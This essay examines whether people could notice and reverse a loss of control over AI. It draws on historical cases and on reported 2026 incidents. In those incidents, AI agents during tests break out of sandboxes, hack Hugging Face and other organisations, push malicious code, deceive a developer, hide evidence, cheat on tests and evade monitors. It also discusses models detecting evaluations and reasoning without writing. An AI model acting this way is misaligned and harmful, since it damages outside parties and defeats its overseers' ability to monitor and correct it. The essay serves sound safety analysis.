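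This would catch an AI that misunderstood what people wanted, but it might not catch one that understood and behaved well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings, that AI can help detect deception, and that other defences would remain if detection failed. But the signs a safety team finds may not be clear enough to change a decision. In *AI 2027*, the safety team finds signs of deception in Agent-4 and still loses the vote.

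A slower process gives people more time to act on a warning. Suppose an undeniable warning comes 40% of the way along the path to complete dependence on AI, and the point of no return comes at 70%. If the whole path takes five years, people have a year and a half to respond. If it takes twenty, they have six years. A government that needs three years to respond would succeed only in the slower case, even though the warning is equally clear in both.

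Now suppose the warning comes at 80%. It is six months too late on the fast path and two years too late on the slow one. Slowing the whole process lengthens the gap between the warning and the point of no return but can't change which comes first.

The pace might also change. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but objects that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. In the example, AI could spread at the slow pace for eight years, until the warning at 40%, and then switch to the fast pace. People would again have only a year and a half, and after eight slow years they might expect to have much longer. The reply still says some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because an abnormal technology makes building defences more urgent.

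### Three attempts at correction

To correct a technology, people need to see a problem, broadly agree on its cause, and have the will and the power to act. Three twentieth-century cases show what happens when some of these conditions are met late.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but little damage was visible, and world production recovered. Then, in May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted such a hole. In September 1987, thirteen years after the warning, two dozen countries signed the Montreal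 Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production.

Governments signed the treaty while scientists were still arguing about what had made the hole, and the aircraft measurements that largely settled the matter came just afterward. The treaty was too weak at first, since it only halved production, and governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992. Agreement was easier because a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes.

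Even so, the hole kept growing for years, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level in about 2066. By 1987 it was too late to prevent some of the damage, but there was still time to prevent much worse. In a later simulation led by NASA scientists, unlimited CFC production destroyed about two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

Leaded petrol took far longer to correct. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and the next year five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the wider harm would build up so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol, in cars that needed it, before the public and the government recognised the danger. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research. For the next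 four decades the industry paid for most of that research, and its leading scientist maintained that the exposure was safe.

Agreement on the cause began to form only after 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people were carrying far more lead than was natural. The United States reduced lead in petrol from the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that clean exhaust, and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. People had the power to act throughout those 96 years, and acting worked, as the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. But this came too late for adults who had suffered brain damage from lead as children.

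Australians lost the power to stop the cane toad's spread. In 1935 government scientists working with the sugar industry imported about a hundred of the toads from Hawaii to Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop. Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that the toads could become as great a pest as the rabbit. The federal government stopped further releases late that year, then allowed them again in 1936. By early 1937 the scientists had released more than 60,000 young toads. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they spread to the Northern Territory in the 1980s, Kakadu National Park in 2001 and Western Australia in 2009, poisoning the native animals that tried to eat them. Australia now has perhaps 200 million, and nobody knows how to get rid of them.

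| | Warning | Damage hard to deny | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1974 | 1985 | 1987 treaty |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | 1970s | 1996 in the United States, 2021 worldwide |
| Cane toads | 1935 | Decades after release | None so far |

The toads come closest to the pattern in the checkmate argument. The point of no return probably came within a year or two of their arrival, but much of the harm came fifty to seventy years later. Australia had a working checkpoint, the halt of 1935, and gave it up. The delay did not make the toads easier to remove, because they were breeding the whole time.

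The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives more encouraging examples. Steamboat, mining, meatpacking and aviation companies cut corners on safety until regulators penalized them for it. More recently, the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its safer rival Waymo after losing its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where regulators have acted slowly. When a car hits someone, the cause of the injury is obvious, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. They think some uses of AI will be like cars and others like social media.

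### Easy to change early, hard to change late

Henderson's warning about petrol anticipated Collingridge's dilemma, which the British technology scholar David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what is wrong with it. By the time they know, companies, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

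If the dilemma applies to AI, people won't know what to correct until much of the approach time has passed, and correction will be most expensive at the end, when they know most. But Collingridge described technology that is expensive to change, not impossible to change, and leaded petrol was phased out even though it was deeply entrenched. His dilemma therefore gives only partial support to the checkmate argument.

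Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised choosing technologies that would be easy to correct, watching for mistakes and keeping alternatives available. A hospital that practised working without its AI systems would be following his advice. Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience policies for similar reasons.

AI differs from Collingridge's picture because researchers warned about takeover by misaligned AI long before anyone could build a dangerous one. The present resembles the years between 1974 and 1985, when scientists had a theory of ozone depletion but had not yet found the ozone hole. The damage became visible in 1985, while there was still time to limit it. If the checkmate argument is right, the first damage from AI large enough to convince everyone may come only after people have lost control.

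### Technologies that don't resist

People who made money from CFCs and lead resisted efforts to phase them out, and with lead, their resistance was enough to delay correction for most of a century. A misaligned AI could have the same kind of human defenders. Unlike the chemicals, it could also act to protect itself by hiding evidence, making copies of itself or persuading officials to leave it alone. Other things being equal, it would probably be harder to correct than lead was.

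However, AI that doesn't resist may be faster to correct than past cases suggest. A country that stopped selling leaded petrol had to change its refineries and wait for drivers to replace old cars. A company can withdraw an AI model in an afternoon if it still controls the computers and its customers can manage without the model.

The toads show that something can defeat correction without a plan, since they only had to reproduce faster than people could catch them. An AI that copied itself would share this advantage, and unlike the toads, it could also learn from failed attempts to remove it. But it would need computers with electricity and maintenance, while toads can live without any infrastructure.

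The historical record is also biased. People who are still in control will always find that no earlier technology permanently took it from them, whether their ancestors were careful or lucky. A long list of successful corrections is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Governments also had two chances to strengthen the ozone treaty after getting it wrong. Elsewhere in their paper, Swoboda and colleagues note that if superintelligence does threaten humanity's existence, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

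History is therefore most useful for judging the approach time, when AI systems either don't resist correction or resist it badly. It suggests that warnings alone rarely lead to action, that visible damage helps a great deal, and that more than a decade can pass between the two. It is much less useful for judging what people could do after a capable AI had secured its position.

### When speed itself removes control

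A thirteen-year response was fast enough for the ozone layer because the atmosphere changed slowly. AI Impacts sets out an argument that people could lose control simply because AI changes technology and society too quickly. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. If events move too fast for them to have any meaningful influence, nobody will be steering towards a future that people want, and the future will probably be bad. The argument doesn't require an AI with hostile aims or a single AI with decisive power.

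AI Impacts distinguishes several kinds of speed. AI systems might act much faster than the people they replace. New AI systems might follow one another faster than other technologies of similar importance have. AI might also invent other things, such as weapons, at an unusual rate, or society might change faster in response. A country could cope with some of these and not others. For example, a bank might use an automatic halt to stop a trading system that acts in milliseconds, but an automatic halt wouldn't help a parliament faced with a new kind of weapon every month.

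*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that societies have always lived with conflicting values and badly designed rules, and have survived partly because events moved slowly enough for them to muddle through. It argues that advanced AI would remove that margin of error by speeding everything up. If factories had released CFCs ten times faster after 1974 while diplomats worked at their usual pace, 130 years' worth of emissions at the actual rate would have gone into the air before the treaty.

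One reply, which AI Impacts lists among its counterarguments, is that AI should also help people detect and respond to problems faster. If danger and defence both moved ten times faster, people might be no worse off. But some parts of a response are hard to speed up. Even if AI can draft a treaty in a minute, governments still have to decide whether they trust each other. AI Impacts also asks whether deliberate steering has ever contributed much to humanity's survival, and notes that the argument would have applied to many earlier technologies that turned out not to need such worry.

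The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, argues that if little time separates the first serious incidents from highly capable AI, there won't be time for the lessons of those incidents to affect research and policy. The warning would come before the point of no return, as the critics expect, but people would still fail to use it.

### AI 2040: buying approach time

The most ambitious proposal for slowing AI down comes from people who accept the checkmate argument. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026 and written by six people including Thomas Larsen, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, describes Plan A, which the project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look*, Larsen says that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

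Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the Plan A scenario, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. Neither trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. They first take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. Next they track down existing chips, and the planners estimate that they could find 98.5% of them. They then move the chips to data centres where inspectors from both countries can check what the chips are running.

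From the early 2030s, the two governments raise the permitted level of AI capability together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the greatest human geniuses. Billions of these systems then work on how to align a superintelligence. People don't have to trust them, because other AI systems watch everything they do, and the data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

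Alexander says these precautions would not contain a superintelligence. The plan therefore puts nearly all its safety work before superintelligence exists and doesn't depend on any harm delay. He also explains why the two countries can't wait a century. Arms control agreements tend to break down, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might be able to build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and methods would eventually let small groups do it too, so approach time bought this way runs out.

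Under the plan, in about 2040, once people are very sure that the AI systems are aligned, they give the systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to decide ordinary policy. This could be a deliberate step past the point of no return. If people had misjudged the systems' aims, they might be unable to take back control of the weapons. The plan's extra decade is valuable mainly because it gives people more time to judge those aims correctly.

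Some critics doubt that the scenario's politics are realistic. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that the scenario depends on American leaders seeing AI by 2028 as a race with China towards superintelligence, whereas most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues. The reader thinks that if the public became frightened enough, a candidate could win votes more easily by promising to take over the AI companies. Alexander admits that the scenario assumes America makes good decisions, though it is meant to show other countries behaving realistically. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

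Semafor reports that the plan has also drawn criticism from accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, objects to the economics and thinks one absurd premise is reason to doubt the rest. Some of the scenario's numbers are hard to believe. Its yearly payment to each citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Inspecting data centres doesn't depend on such growth, but the plan's political appeal partly does, because Alexander hopes enormous wealth will win over people who want AI to move faster.

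Narayanan and Kapoor's writings suggest a deeper objection, which is that attempts to restrict who can build AI fail in practice and make society more fragile, because safety comes to depend on a single barrier. They argue that nuclear controls worked as well as they did because bombs require enriched uranium, and that AI has no comparable bottleneck. Plan A treats advanced chips as the bottleneck. Its supporters can point out that few factories make them, though they concede that this advantage will fade. The plan is also meant to avoid concentrating power by making AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

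An agreement to extend the approach time would itself take time to put in place. The equipment for monitoring the data centres would take one or two years to develop, and the two governments would have to negotiate first. If people lose control within a year, as Lifland fears they might, an agreement signed today could come into force too late.

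## What AI systems have shown so far about noticing and reversing a loss of control

In 2026, AI companies lost control of some of their own systems and then got it back. During tests and training, the systems broke into real organisations' computers, which nobody had intended, and in one case the developer didn't find out for about seven months. The value of approach time depends on how fast people notice a problem, how they stop it and how much of the damage they can repair. These incidents provide some evidence on all three, although none came close to a takeover.

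### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release could attack computer systems. Many copies of the models worked on the test at once, as agents that could use software by themselves. They ran in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Some agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers.

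Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it shut the intruder out on 13 July, two days after the break-in began, and told the public on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew by then that AI agents were responsible, but not whose model was behind them. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's staff didn't find evidence that the intruder was theirs until 20 July, after an alert about their internal network.

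OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that warnings had come much earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in a shared storage system, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this at about that time. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to the notes, and the staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the storage system, staff found that agents had taken it over. Staff blocked the route and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day.

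OpenAI took nine days to discover the break-in, but its staff had seen agents reach the internet more than six weeks before it happened. They had the power to act throughout, and stopping the test on 27 June might well have prevented the break-in. The missing condition for correcting a technology was agreement about the problem, because the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know how significant the notes were.

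Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, but it could not undo the agents' copying of private data and four private code repositories. OpenAI's clean-up was slow too. On 19 July a different research model found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every job using the original research model's family, and on 29 July they shut down a version they had missed.

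The agents were cheating on a test, not seeking power. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the notes. An AI system trying to put a copy of itself beyond OpenAI's reach would have had up to twelve days, from 8 to 20 July. But it might have set off other alarms, since moving a large model takes far more network traffic than looking up answers.

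### Incidents that nobody saw at the time

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The instructions for these tests stated that there was no internet connection, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left one open. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January.

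Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes what the models did in runs that each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious program into a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that its surroundings were real. But when Anthropic reran the situation from points along the way, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance.

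In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. In experiments, stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as reckless and the reasoning as biased towards finishing the task. Its staff's first reading was wrong even though they had the complete record of every action, faced no opponent and had no deadline set by events.

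The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a similar incident of its own on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* adds that the model tried to hide evidence and that researchers halted the exercise after about an hour.

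OpenAI was also late to discover another case. On 18 June, one of its agents, looking for figures on public spending on medicines, got into an Australian government health portal without permission and opened some private files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian report, says OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. No individual's personal data was involved.

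| Incident | Time until the developer or tester knew | Who found it | How it ended | Done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | About seven months | Anthropic, searching old records | Before anyone noticed | Break-ins at outside organisations |
| Australian health portal, June | 54 days | OpenAI, reviewing past activity | Before anyone noticed | Private files opened |
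| Hugging Face, July | 9 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face shut the agents out | Private data and code copied |
| AISI exercise, reported in August | About an hour | AISI | Staff halted it | A real developer deceived |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | 15 minutes | An automatic monitor | Staff stopped it by hand | At least 18 questions sent to an outside chatbot |

The delays get shorter down the table, from months to minutes, mainly because in the last two cases the developers or testers had a person or system monitoring live. That is encouraging, since people can choose to install live monitoring. But the table can only include incidents that someone found. OpenAI has told dozens of organisations about agents that got round their security or affected them in other ways, and it expects its review of past activity to take months.

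### Pausing and stopping

The September incident began during a routine exercise in which an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post using an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent first got through, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

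OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. It announced the pause in late September and restarted training on 1 October. It had also paused some training for two weeks in the summer, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connects to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI therefore stopped twice in three months, at least partly, while its rivals carried on, although a common argument for the checkmate view is that competition prevents companies from stopping. But neither pause was long, and a company that suspends its own research gives up much less than a country that switches off the systems running its power grid.

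Before and after the restart, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own defences. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service still connected to the training systems, and that these weaknesses gave them some internet access. This was more than two months after OpenAI began tightening its security. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents also escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them and found a hidden way to communicate. OpenAI says it has fixed these problems, and it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

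This result supports Buterin's hope that defenders with capable AI will find flaws before attackers do. It also supports the other side, because people had trusted barriers that had many flaws, and they know only about the flaws their current models could find. A more capable model might find others.

On 9 November OpenAI introduced a central stop system called Control Room. Every research job must get an identity number from it, and each time the job requests output from a model, the computers running the model check whether that number is still valid. If a monitor or a researcher cancels the number, output stops within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and that if Control Room breaks down, every job loses its output.

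CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a system has decided to stop the job. In September the whole process took about 168 minutes: 15 to raise the alert, 3 for a person to respond and 150 to end the run. Control Room could remove nearly all of those 150 minutes if staff had already decided to stop the run. It would have changed nothing on 27 June, when staff looked at the warning and decided to let the test continue.

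The system also works only on computers that request its permission, and a model copied onto a stolen machine would never do so. Control Room therefore makes correction faster during the approach time but gives people no way to regain control once a model is running elsewhere. Its rule that a breakdown stops everything suits a research laboratory, where an idle hour costs money, but a hospital that depended on AI would probably want work to continue during a breakdown.

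OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these measures as layers, so that one can catch what another misses. The company now also requires a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a job is safe to run. The September run already had one, based on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but OpenAI later found similar cases that its monitors had rated as less serious than they were.

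### Harder to monitor

Much of what companies know about these incidents comes from the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that its agents wrote openly about deceiving the software that graded them. They tried to erase or alter records of how they got their answers, but none of the attempts OpenAI saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors relied on.

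That openness may not last. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One is models' need to write out their steps. When AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. These figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that can do more without writing has less need to reveal a plan in text.

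AISI also asked models to leave certain subjects out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still made mistakes when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The experiment doesn't show how often models would do this without being asked.

In a third experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. With the weakest defences, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no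 sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

OpenAI's researchers also expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that better basic training and some design changes help models reason without writing, while later stages of training can give them more control over what they write. The measures are imperfect, but they point in that direction.

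Monitors can also fail when a model writes out plenty of reasoning. Anthropic used its own incidents to test new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's statements that everything around it was simulated as true. Monitors that checked the model's actions in real time would have caught it.

### What a good test result is worth

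If a model can detect that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may not show how it will behave elsewhere. In one of AISI's tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has dangerous aims. A safe model always passes the company's test, and a dangerous one that can't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

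(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

If a dangerous model recognises the test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it would pass 96.8% of the time. A pass would then lower the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 9.7%, so the company would learn almost nothing from it.

AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like the dangerous model in this example. A model can mention that it may be in a test without acting any differently. A model that always suspected a test would also have reason to behave well all the time. The problem arises when a model can tell tests from real use, and some evidence suggests that models can. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models in a safety test and in similar real work for OpenAI's programming tool. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones, according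 to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

The study's main result, which was a surprise, was that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. This was probably because they misjudged what the test was for. When a model guessed the purpose correctly, it passed 61% of the time. When it thought the test was checking whether it would resist malicious instructions, it passed 23% of the time, presumably because it treated the warnings as a trick. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concludes that awareness of a test can make misbehaviour look rarer or more common than it really is. It also reports that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the test still had some value for comparing them.

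In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of being tested appeared to shape one of Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of Anthropic's audits of the model, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

The same uncertainty applies to the most encouraging result from the 2026 incidents. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 case as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain at least some of the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or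 because they were aware of being tested.

For the checkmate argument, the dangerous case is an AI system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. The 2026 models instead misbehaved early, clumsily and often in writing. But the tests that would reveal a system that waits longer are becoming less useful.

### Has the loss of control begun?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published before the summer's incidents, judged that today's AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. But an essay that July in the magazine *Noema* argued that the transition has already begun.

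On the safety report's strict definition, the incidents don't contradict its judgement. People regained control each time, with effort and expense well short of extreme, so the events would rank low on Apollo Research's scale of persistence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed more skill at attacking computer systems than most people had seen from AI, but they depended on models running on OpenAI's computers, which OpenAI could turn off. But the judgement applies to the systems the report could assess, and it needs updating as models change. AISI's result for reasoning without writing rose from six minutes to forty in what seems to be a single generation of models.

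The claim that a transition has begun could be true even if no AI system is capable of a takeover, if people were handing over decisions that they would find hard to take back. The incidents include one example. After finding its fourth case, Anthropic searched 481 million records of AI activity, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review. Reading those at a minute each would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work, so Claude reviewed them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex both helped to debug the systems used to test them.

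So people already need AI to supervise AI, and they couldn't go back to doing it by hand without running far fewer systems. OpenAI's pauses show that running fewer is still possible. The transition may well have begun, in the sense that people rely on AI for part of their control over it, but that is a long way from a point of no return. The checkmate argument is about whether people could still stop these systems, and the evidence from 2026 supports the safety report on that question.

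### Indicators and warnings

A proposal published in February 2026 is to watch for loss of control using indicators and warnings, a method intelligence services use to anticipate attacks. Analysts work out what an enemy would have to do before attacking, such as cancelling leave or moving ammunition forward. They then watch for those steps and warn decision-makers when enough of them appear. The method suits the checkmate argument because it can give warning before harm occurs.

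An indicator of a loss of control is useful only if it changes while people can still act. Many things that people might watch for would come too late, such as food shortages caused by AI systems or a failed attempt to shut down a system running on computers nobody can reach. The cases from 2026 suggest several indicators that could change early enough.

| Possible early indicator | What people had seen by December 2026 |
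|---|---|
| Agents break out of their limits more often, or more seriously, as training goes on | OpenAI found this afterwards in the training of its research model |
| Monitors miss more escape attempts | 45% for Mythos 5.2, against less than 15% for earlier models |
| Models behave differently when they suspect a test | Yes, though not always for the better |
| Developers can't account for every version of a model | OpenAI missed one for six days |
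| The time from an alert to a stop gets longer | 168 minutes in September, before Control Room |
| People can't do without AI when they try | Little evidence, because few have tried |

OpenAI's records contained the first of these signs before the Hugging Face break-in. Over one training run, agents probed the systems around them more and more often, and their unauthorised messages to one another grew more serious. OpenAI measured this only when it later reviewed the records, so the trend gave no warning at the time.

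Intelligence services have also often failed at the next step. In 1973 Israeli analysts saw Egyptian and Syrian forces gathering and concluded they were there for an exercise. OpenAI's staff made a comparable mistake on 27 June. One remedy is to agree beforehand how to respond to each indicator. Suppose one alert in a hundred comes before a serious break-in, stopping a test for a day costs $1 million, and a break-in costs $200 million. Stopping for every alert would cost $100 million for each break-in prevented, half the cost of the break-in itself. Staff who judged each alert separately and called it harmless would be right 99 times out of 100, but ignoring the alerts would still cost more on average than stopping.

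The method is weaker against an opponent that knows the list. An army can move its ammunition at night, and a capable AI system could avoid doing whatever its developers had said they would watch for. Indicators that don't depend on an AI system's own behaviour are less vulnerable to this. For example, a power station's engineers can check for themselves whether it can run for a week without AI.

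These measurements mean more when compared with earlier forecasts. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to forecast that people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems would erode unless somebody intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had tested new models for *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) and found many of the relevant properties weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". If governments had agreed in May to restrict any model that escaped its monitor in, say, at least 40% of its attempts, Mythos 5.2 would have crossed that threshold before its release.
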